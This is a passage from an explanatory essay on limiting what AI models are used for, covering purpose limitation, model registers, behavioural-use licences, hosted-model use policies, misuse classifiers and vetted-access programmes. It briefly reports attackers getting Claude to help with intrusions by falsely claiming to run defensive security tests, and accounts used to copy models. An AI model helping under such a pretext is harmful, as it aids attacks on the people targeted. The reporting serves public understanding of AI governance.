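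The comparison can also block good uses. In another of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's examples, a social media platform predicts which users drink heavily to show them information about addiction services. They treat this first use as plausibly beneficial, but a strict version of the rule would forbid the model from the start, because people clicked "like" to respond to their friends' posts, not to have their drinking assessed. At one point Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier limit a model to the purposes for which its data was collected, and elsewhere they require only that its purpose be compatible with those. They leave the choice to future research and reject the GDPR's five compatibility factors as too vague.

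Comparing a model's new use with its original purpose is most useful for keeping promises. Patients who donate recordings for medical research have been told what the recordings are for, and a hospital that sells the resulting model to an insurer breaks its promise to them even if no data leaks. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that people may stop volunteering if this happens. That is a good reason for a rule about hospitals, universities and publicly funded research, where the promise is specific and the public has paid for the work, but a weaker reason for a rule about every model.

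Ruschemeier herself has questioned the paired rule for datasets. She told heise online that datasets are much harder to regulate than models, because a powerful model needs a certain infrastructure, while data can turn up anywhere. She also saw no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data in general, since a liberal state must justify each restriction by the harm it prevents, and anonymised data is not harmful as such. She suggested concentrating on the large technology companies and making them prove where their training data came from. This would be easier to enforce, but it might miss the small company that buys a hospital's recordings.

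The proposal improves on the AI Act by taking the power to define a model's purpose away from companies, but it would give a public authority the power to widen that purpose. The history of Eurodac suggests that governments use such powers. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the imbalance of power is no better when the state uses predictive models. A police force that wanted the hospital's detector would be asking another part of the same state for permission. An independent court or regulator would help only if it could refuse the request.

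### Could a register record what models are for?

Much of the proposal depends on a register. In a 2025 talk at Oxford, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggested building it into the AI Act's database and using tiers to decide which models to register, monitor or restrict. The Act already requires providers of most high-risk systems to enter each system's intended purpose there. But the database lists systems rather than models, so it would include the insurer's pricing software but not the hospital model inside it.

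Other researchers have proposed registers for models without linking them to purpose limitation. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should require developers to register their most capable models before deploying them. They observe that registers in other industries may record a product's intended use along with its technical specifications. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's register of products containing radioactive material includes limits on each product's use and the conditions for distributing and possessing it. The EU's chemicals register records how substances are used, and the most worrying substances need special authorisation.

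For AI, McKernon and colleagues propose a more modest register, with no licences or mandatory standards. The developer would report the model's size, training data, computing power, test results and security, describe its functions, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. However, the same function can serve different purposes. "Estimates the likelihood of depression from speech" describes the detector equally well in a psychiatric ward and in a recruiter's office. To be useful for purpose limitation, the entry would also need to state who may use the model and for which decisions.

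The two registers would also contain different models. McKernon and colleagues would set the threshold above the models available when they wrote, to keep the burden low and cover only the next generation of highly capable models. A voice model trained on a few thousand patients would never reach that threshold, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would include it because of what an insurer could do with it. They would also make their register public so that patients and journalists could look up a model, while McKernon and colleagues want theirs to be "pragmatically confidential".

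The enforcement scheme that McKernon and colleagues propose would still suit a purpose rule. Besides fining developers a percentage of turnover, they would make companies that use a frontier model check that it is registered. If the entry included a purpose, a company would have to read it before using the model and could not later claim not to have known it. If every high-risk product's entry also named the models it was built from, an inspector could look up an insurer's pricing software and find that it contained a model registered for psychiatric diagnosis, provided that both the hospital and the insurer had filled in their entries honestly.

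## Licences that restrict what downloaded models may be used for

A developer that publishes its model's weights can limit how others use them, without waiting for a law or a register, by attaching a behavioural-use licence. This lets people use and adapt the model but prohibits a list of harmful uses. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). The OpenRAIL versions let people share and sell what they build under the same restrictions. Meta's own licence for its Llama models includes a similar list.

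### What each clause is for

The August 2022 OpenRAIL licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion begins by allowing anyone to copy, alter and distribute the model free of charge. The licence relies on copyright. If the developers own the copyright in the weights, nobody else may copy them without permission, and the developers can attach conditions to that permission.

The main condition is a list of forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion's list includes breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing people, discriminating against them on legally protected grounds and giving medical advice. Meta keeps its list in a separate use policy, which the Llama licence incorporates. The forbidden uses include terrorism, harassment, unlicensed professional practice and military uses.

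A flow-down clause requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the model to. Under OpenRAIL, someone who shares an adapted model can choose new terms for it but must keep the ban on forbidden uses as an enforceable provision. The clause also covers a new model trained to imitate the original. The Llama licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the agreement, as do Google's Gemma terms.

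The developer also needs a way to end a user's permission. Meta can terminate the Llama licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The Stable Diffusion licence reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer has no way to do this with an ordinary file of weights.

A standard list of banned uses can fit a particular model badly. Suppose an American hospital wants to publish a depression detector like the one in the earlier examples. Stable Diffusion's licence bans medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, so its terms could rule out the detector's intended use. The hospital would do better to write its own list that includes hiring and insurance.

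*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online generator for tailored licences, with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. They often chose clauses against disinformation and seldom chose those about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues suspect that users found it hard to imagine how a text generator could cause a death.

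### Which models carry restrictions

Most popular open-weight models have no terms restricting what they may be used for. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2026 (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). They found a use policy for 21.2 per cent of them. Another 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, which allow nearly any use.

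Figures for the whole site depend on what researchers count. McDuff and colleagues found behavioural-use clauses on 12.1 per cent of almost 650,000 licensed models in 2025. Jewitt, Li and colleagues, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found AI-specific licences, a broader category, on 19.0 per cent of about 605,000 licensed models.

The licences for Llama and Gemma restrict how the models may be used, as do those for BLOOM and StarCoder, which came out of open research projects. The Mistral, IBM Granite, Microsoft Phi and Alibaba Qwen families mostly have open-source licences without use restrictions, and OpenAI chose such a licence for its gpt-oss models in 2025. Some developers have switched between the two. DeepSeek released V3 with use restrictions in December 2024 and R1 under the permissive MIT licence a month later. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL licence to an open-source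 one and back. McDuff and colleagues attribute this switching partly to uncertainty about restrictions that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

Use restrictions also conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which bars licences from discriminating against any field of endeavour. A licence that forbids military use therefore isn't open source. Some developers use an open-source licence and publish a separate use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the licences nor the documentation on Hugging Face mentioned it. Most Qwen models come under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without requiring the user to accept anything, and sets out all the conditions for passing the model on. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses, so someone who downloads Qwen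 under Apache 2.0 already has permission to do what the policy forbids.

### Does anyone own the weights?

Even a carefully drafted licence may not be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley (2024) make the fullest case for doubting enforceability in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, which deals mainly with American law.

Suppose the hospital publishes its detector under a licence that forbids use in hiring. A start-up accepts the licence, downloads the detector, improves it and uploads the new version under the MIT licence. A recruitment company downloads the start-up's version, which has no visible restrictions, and runs it on job applicants.

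If the hospital owned copyright in the weights, it might be able to sue both companies. The start-up had permission to copy the model only on certain conditions, and it could not give the recruitment company more permission than it had itself. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source software licence could be enforced through copyright. But courts distinguish conditions tied to the copyright grant from other promises, which are enforceable only as contracts. The hospital might struggle to persuade a court that a ban on using the model for hiring was closely enough connected to copying.

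But Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect weights. American copyright requires a human author. The hospital's engineers choose the recordings and the training method, but an algorithm sets the individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers to people who prompt an image generator, whom the US Copyright Office likens to clients instructing an artist. They add that weights are functional, since they amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright excludes procedures.

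Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that no human wrote out by hand. They argue that weights have no human-written original, whereas a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote. This seems right for a model with billions of weights, because most of its behaviour comes from training, although engineers can edit some of it precisely.

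The other routes to copyright look worse:

- A developer might own its selection of training data, but most large developers collect data automatically and filter it by machine, which may not be creative enough. The finished model also rarely resembles the dataset closely enough to count as a copy.
- It might argue that the model has memorised works the developer owns. That would mean admitting that models store copyrighted works, which is what authors suing AI companies say. A Munich court accepted this argument against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025.
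- It probably does own the software that runs the model, but users can replace that software easily.

No court seems to have settled whether copyright protects model weights, and Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent in 2026. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author, which supports Henderson and Lemley's argument, but the case was about a picture rather than weights. Henderson and Lemley also cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law.

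### A contract binds only the people who made it

Without copyright, the hospital has to rely on contract. The start-up clicked to accept the licence, and American courts generally enforce such agreements. They are more sceptical when a website merely links to its terms without giving the user real notice of them. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source, but copies are also available on pages where users don't have to agree to anything.

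The recruitment company in the example never agreed to the restrictions. Copyright can be enforced against anyone, but a contract normally binds only its parties, so the hospital probably has no claim against the company that is screening applicants. The flow-down clause should have prevented this, but it was only a promise by the start-up, which broke it. Even if the start-up had kept its promise, the recruitment company would have owed its duty to the start-up, not to the hospital, and the start-up might not care how its customers hire.

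Even the claim against the start-up could fail. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that create rights equivalent to copyright. This rule, known as pre-emption, is meant to stop companies from using private terms to restrict material that Congress left free for anyone to use.

American courts disagree about how far pre-emption reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago held that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. In 2022, a New York appeals court held that copyright law pre-empted a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which said that Google had breached its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated its claim as an attempt to control copying.

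The hospital's ban is more likely to survive than Genius's terms, because it governs what someone does with the model after copying it. Henderson and Lemley agree that bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive than terms that stop a user from building a rival model. But they warn that courts might extend the reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which a Californian judge objected to a platform using mass-market terms to set up its own private copyright system. They expect specific terms that have little to do with copying to fare best, which would favour "do not use this model to select job applicants" over "do not cause harm".

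### What a developer could win, and why none has sued

If the hospital got past all this, it would still have to show what it had lost. It gave the detector away, so it can't claim an unpaid fee. The rejected applicants suffered the harm, but contract damages would cover only the hospital's own losses. It might argue that the scandal had harmed its reputation or made patients less willing to donate recordings, but it would struggle to put a figure on either. A court order to stop would be more useful than money, if the hospital could find everyone who had a copy.

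As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful use. They point out that there were obvious test cases, since people had adapted open image generators to make sexual images of real people without consent, in breach of most of these models' licences. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued websites that offered to make such images, under California's law on unlawful business practices.

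In 2023, Meta tried to control the spread of the first version of Llama by sending copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting it. It gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

Henderson and Lemley suggest that these companies are reluctant to sue because a lawsuit could backfire. Many AI companies train on material scraped from websites whose terms forbid scraping, so a strong precedent for enforcing website terms could be used against them. A company that sued over its licence and lost would also show everyone else that they could ignore it. These risks explain the reluctance better than cost alone, since several of the companies are among the richest in the world. Universities and small developers don't have the scraping problem, but they seldom have the money or staff to trace misuse.

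### How restrictions disappear

The start-up in the example did something quite common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each adapted model to the one it came from. The licence changed in 14.98 per cent of the 320,065 links. The changes were mostly from Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL terms to permissive licences, and Gemma's terms were most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued.

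The figure covers licence changes of every kind, and many of the parent models had no use restrictions, so it doesn't measure how often restrictions are dropped when the parent model has them.

Longer chains are hard to study because so many licence labels are missing. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and trained software to infer missing licences from each model's configuration file and tags. They judged 34.8 per cent of the licence patterns incompatible before filling the gaps and 36.8 per cent afterwards. In about a fifth of the incompatible cases, an ordinary licence followed one with AI-specific restrictions. The most common problem was a commercial licence on a model descended from a non-commercial one.

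Jewitt, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that load popular Hugging Face models. They found 362,424 links between a model and an application whose licences they could compare, and counted a licence conflict in 35.5 per cent of them. When the model had an AI-specific licence, the application kept a licence of that type only 0.4 per cent of the time.

The 0.4 per cent figure is easy to misread because many programs don't contain the model, only an instruction to fetch it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. A developer who puts an MIT licence on such a program may be licensing only their own code. Jewitt and colleagues treat these cases as conflicts because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. When they used an EU compatibility table designed for ordinary software, the conflict rate fell to 3.2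 per cent. They argue, fairly, that the table misses the AI-specific duties, but the gap shows how much the conflict rate depends on interpretation. The study is good evidence that application developers rarely repeat use restrictions, but weaker evidence that they break them. Jewitt and colleagues did not examine what anyone used the applications for.

Much of the loss of licence terms is probably due to carelessness. Permissive licences mainly require people to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 per cent of permissively labelled models lacked the licence text. Only 5.75 per cent of applications kept the notice from a model that came with the proper paperwork. If people don't pass on a notice that places no burden on them, they are unlikely to pass on a list of prohibitions.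 The same audit found both the licence text and a copyright notice in 74.2 per cent of the GitHub applications, so programmers can follow the rules where the habit is established. Better defaults on Hugging Face might therefore help, such as automatically copying the parent model's terms to each adapted model.

### What a weak licence can still do

Supporters of behavioural-use licences accept many of these problems. McDuff and colleagues, who helped develop RAIL, say that tools for tracking whether people obey the terms are "severely lacking". They suggest fingerprinting models, watermarking their outputs and giving the public a way to report violations. Fingerprinting could help the hospital prove that the recruitment company's model was derived from its own, but it would not show that the company was using the model to reject people.

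Their case for the licences depends only partly on courts. A licence shows users what the developer considers unacceptable, and similar clauses now appear in many licences, which may help to form a common standard. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which found that people feel they should keep contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. They also report that machine learning researchers take these terms seriously.

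Large companies have more practical reasons to comply. They have legal departments, assets worth suing for and customers who may question their conduct, and even a doubtful claim can be expensive to defend against. Some also need the developer's goodwill. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that the Llama 3.1 licence requires very large platforms to get separate permission from Meta. A company that needs this permission, or hopes for early access to the next model, would be unwise to ignore the use policy. If the recruitment company were a well-known multinational, a letter from the hospital might be enough to make it comply.

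The licences probably work best on organisations that are visible, cautious and have something to lose. That has some value, since such organisations can affect millions of people, but the burden also falls on people who were unlikely to do much harm. Henderson and Lemley worry particularly about safety researchers. The Llama 3.2 licence forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards, which criminals will do anyway, and makes no exception for people trying in good faith to find flaws.

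Governments could give licence terms more force by backing them with legislation. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI systems to build hidden labels into generated content, and to require by contract that licensees preserve the system's ability to add them. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce the contract. But the duty to stop comes from the Act itself, so it may bind a licensee even if copyright does not protect the weights. A legislature could give the same backing to a licence term that bans using a model for hiring. But it might do better to ban the use directly, as Henderson and Lemley recommend, because a direct ban would also cover people who never received the licence.

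### Llama and two armies

A 2024 case tested Meta's licence against users with little to fear from an American court. In June, Chinese researchers, including some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, published a paper about ChatBIT, an early Llama model they had adapted to answer military questions. They intended it to help process intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters reported on the work on 1 November.

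Meta's use policy clearly prohibited military and espionage uses. The breach came to light because the researchers described it publicly, not because Meta detected it. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and played down the importance of a single outdated model given how much China was spending on its own AI. Meta had no practical way to punish the researchers or take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that, because such licences are generally hard to enforce, access to weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms attached to them.

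On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. It made an exception to its ban on military use for them, and extended the exception to some allied governments. Meta had lined up more than a dozen companies, so it had probably been preparing the announcement before the report appeared.

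The ban did not stop the Chinese researchers, and Meta waived it for the American military. A reader of the original policy could reasonably have thought that Meta objected to all military use, although a company is entitled to choose its customers and can consistently help one army and not another. Outside programmers had improved Llama while that policy was in force, and the licence gave them no say in the exception.

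## Use policies and access controls on models the developer hosts

Meta couldn't take Llama back from the Chinese researchers because they had their own copy. If they had used a model on Meta's servers, Meta could have cut off their access. A company that hosts its model can read requests, refuse them and close accounts without first having to convince a court that it owns the weights.

### From the written policy to a closed account

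A customer accepts the use policy when opening an account. For most accounts, the developer checks little beyond an email address and a payment method. Requests then pass through classifiers, which are usually smaller models trained to recognise particular kinds of dangerous request or answer. A classifier can block an answer or flag the exchange for review. Staff review some of the flagged exchanges and decide whether to act against the customer.

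Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn customers, or to slow, suspend or end their access, over a violation that is only suspected. A blocked request doesn't count as a violation by itself, which is sensible because classifiers also block innocent work. Google's help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated detection and human review. Repeat offenders can face restrictions on their whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and photographs. Google and OpenAI both allow users to appeal.

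All this can happen within hours, whereas the Irish regulator took six years to decide the LinkedIn case. But the developer writes the rule, investigates the breach and decides the penalty. It can normally do no more than exclude the customer, who can then try a competitor or download an open-weight model.

OpenAI used to require something closer to purpose specification. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers once had to submit each application for review and wait for approval. OpenAI stopped making them wait in October 2022, and in November it dropped registration and relied on monitoring instead. It launched ChatGPT three weeks later. Reviewing every use of such a product in advance would have been impractical, but without registration OpenAI no longer had a declared purpose to compare with what a customer was doing.

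### What the policies forbid

Current policies mostly list forbidden uses, and the lists differ a lot. OpenAI's latest policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Its privacy rules closely follow several of the EU AI Act's bans, such as those on emotion recognition at work and crime prediction from profiles. OpenAI applies these rules everywhere, so customers in countries without such laws have still agreed to them by contract.

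Anthropic is stricter about policing. Customers may not use its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, or to track people without their consent, and Anthropic names predictive policing and battlefield management as examples. It is more permissive about hiring, credit and insurance. A recruiter may use Claude, Anthropic's model, to rank applicants if a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendations reviews each one, and if the applicants know that AI was involved. Anthropic may be able to see that Claude ranked the applicants, but it can't see whether anyone reviewed the ranking properly before sending out the rejections.

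Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It forbids tracking people without their consent and making harmful automated decisions about jobs, housing or healthcare without human supervision. It does not mention weapons or armed forces, but it bans content that facilitates violence. Google can make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

The shop in the earlier example goes from drafting replies to complaints to ranking the complainers by how likely they are to sue. OpenAI bans classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which probably covers this ranking. Anthropic bans scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent, so its ban may apply, depending on whether being litigious is a form of social behaviour. Google's policy probably allows the ranking unless it breaks privacy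 law. None of the three policies includes a test of whether ranking customers is compatible with answering their complaints, as the GDPR does for the customers' data.

OpenAI's rules on exceptions come closest to addressing that question. OpenAI decides case by case whether to allow a use it otherwise forbids, considering who the partner is, what the partner proposes to do and which safeguards apply. The permission covers only that partner, that use and those conditions.

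### What monitoring has caught

The developers publish reports on misuse they have detected. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI closed the account and learned a good deal about the operation, but doesn't seem to have prevented it.

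The largest figures for misuse concern customers who copy the product. Also in February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. Google reported that someone had sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its reasoning. Developers have a strong commercial reason to look for this kind of misuse, but less reason to look for the shop that ranks its customers, because the shop pays them and doesn't compete with them.

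These reports show that monitoring finds some serious misuse, but not what share it finds, because the companies choose which cases to publish and nobody outside can count the cases they missed. The accounts also completed sixteen million exchanges, a large number, before anyone closed them.

An earlier case shows why a customer's own account of its purpose is weak evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were carrying out defensive tests, which is a legitimate purpose that many real customers have. Anthropic could not easily tell the attackers from those customers by the conversation alone, so it needed to know more about who was asking.

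### Access for people who can prove their purpose

Computer security is an obvious place to try these controls, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Both look for flaws in software, and both may write code that exploits a flaw, which defenders do to prove that the flaw is real. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models therefore block most security work beyond ordinary secure coding. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks removed.

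Since October 2026 there have been three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail:

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission to test them, building tools for such tests | Organisations | 75 |
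| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

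Approval covers only security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent searches for flaws under the rules of a public bug bounty programme. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply separately for each service or product. Anthropic may approve a service in which the firm's staff run the model and give the client a finished report. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without approval.

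This is probably the closest any developer has come to applying purpose limitation to a powerful model. The customer must state a purpose before getting access, and needs the developer's approval before adopting a new one. This is stricter in one respect than the GDPR's compatibility test, because the developer rather than the customer judges the new use, and does so in advance.

Access controls are still much better at checking who users are than what they do. A photo ID proves who someone is, and an accreditation proves that a firm has done honest work before. Neither stops an employee of that firm from testing a system without its owner's consent. Anthropic relies largely on the customer's confirmation that it has permission, backed up by monitoring. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data for monitoring, but those with an existing exemption can use the programme internally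 without any retention. Those customers may well be trustworthy, but if one of them misused the model, an investigator would have few records to examine.

The numerical limits are easier to enforce because nobody has to interpret a purpose to apply them. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose the extra access until the organisation is back under the limit.

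OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that Anthropic rejects may have to compete with rivals that Anthropic accepted. Anthropic publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but a firm that disputes its rejection has no outside body to appeal to.

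### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic's Mythos models are the main test of restricted release so far. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software. The organisations included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By scanning their own code, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within two months.

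In June Anthropic admitted roughly 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

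Anthropic expected to widen access. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such capabilities, and that many other AI companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and announced that the model would soon be available in partners' defence tools too (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The October programme then opened Mythos to anyone who could qualify, including independent researchers. Vetted life scientists can apply through a separate scheme.

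A model that Anthropic first released to protect the world's most important software is now available for biology research and for building offensive tools. This looks a bit like function creep, but the first feature in Koops's definition of that term is that the change is imperceptible, and Anthropic announced each step and published the new conditions. The security purposes also stayed fairly close together, since testing a power grid by attacking it is part of defending it. Biology is further from the original purpose. The GDPR's approach would at least have required someone to explain the link, but Anthropic could decide to make the change without doing so.

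The restrictions have not always worked. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. If the report was right, the group got in through a company to which Anthropic had given access. The incident was still less serious than a theft of the weights, because a host can cut off intruders once it discovers them.

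All access to a hosted model can be suspended, which is not possible for a model like Llama, whose weights people have already downloaded. The US government used its export control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the related model for the general public. It later approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

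### One model behind two sets of filters

Claude Fable 5.2, the public version, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. Limits on the model's use therefore depend on who the customer is and how well the safeguards work.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it announced Fable 5. The two statements may be largely compatible, because a filter that blocks most security work is easier to build than one that can tell a defender from an attacker. But the broader filter also blocks some work by ordinary programmers.

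In an essay at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay to training the next model.

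The pause is good evidence that Anthropic takes the filters seriously, since holding back a finished model costs it money. By pausing, Anthropic also admitted that it could not yet rely on its access rules, perhaps the most elaborate in the industry, for a public release. Anthropic alone decides when the standard has been met. Until then, restricting who gets a model prevents some misuse that the filters can't.

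Even where the restrictions held, they only partly achieved their purpose. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that risk had not yet fallen enough. Fixing flaws remained difficult even though finding them had become easy.

### What Microsoft could not see

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are the clearest case of a large host enforcing a use policy against a government customer, though they involved cloud services rather than a single hosted model. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

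Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry, and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it hired a law firm to do a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for one unit and left its other work with the ministry in place.

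Microsoft promises not to look at its customers' content, so the reviewers did not listen to any recordings. They worked from the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff. From these they could tell how much storage the ministry was using and where, but not whose calls were in it. For that, Microsoft depended on reporters with sources inside the military.

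Microsoft deserves some credit for acting against a valuable customer, and its terms gave it a clear basis to do so. But the Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article, well before Microsoft disabled anything, so the unit apparently kept the recordings even though it lost a supplier.

Companies that host models usually see more than Microsoft did, because they monitor the text going in and out. They lose some of that visibility when they promise a customer to retain nothing. Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. This might catch an obvious breach without giving the developer a bank's or a hospital's secrets, but any records needed for a later investigation would be held by the organisation being investigated.

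### Customers the developer never meets

Vetting also fails if an approved customer, or a criminal with somebody else's password, sells access to strangers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed much of the increase in speed and scale to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. Attackers had repurposed the hacking software, which its makers originally designed for defensive testing.

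When people use a model through a reseller, the developer sees one account, perhaps with a plausible business behind it, and a mix of requests from users it has never checked. Closing the account cuts them all off, but only until the reseller opens another. In its February 2026 report on copying, Anthropic described a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic bans reselling access or passing requests through unauthorised services, and OpenAI requires platforms that give others direct access to its models to get approval first. Hosts also have stronger legal options than a developer whose licence someone has ignored. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to reach its hosted OpenAI models and reselling the access, which some buyers used to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft could rely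 on laws against breaking into computers, so it did not have to show that anyone owned the weights.

It is hard to know how much difference a crackdown on resellers would make. The National Cyber Security Centre named cheap open models as an alternative, so attackers who lose access to resellers can turn to those. The Centre also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Against that kind of attack, restricting the best models may help less than installing updates promptly. The restrictions matter more for work that open models can't yet do.

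### Developers that rewrite their own rules

So far the customer has been the one trying to escape the purpose, but developers have also loosened their own rules.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January, the company published a new version that kept a ban on developing weapons but dropped the broader phrase. In its changelog, OpenAI describes this update as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for particular services, and does not mention the military. The public learned of the change two days later because a reporter at The Intercept compared the versions. OpenAI said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as helping to secure software. It now permits national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

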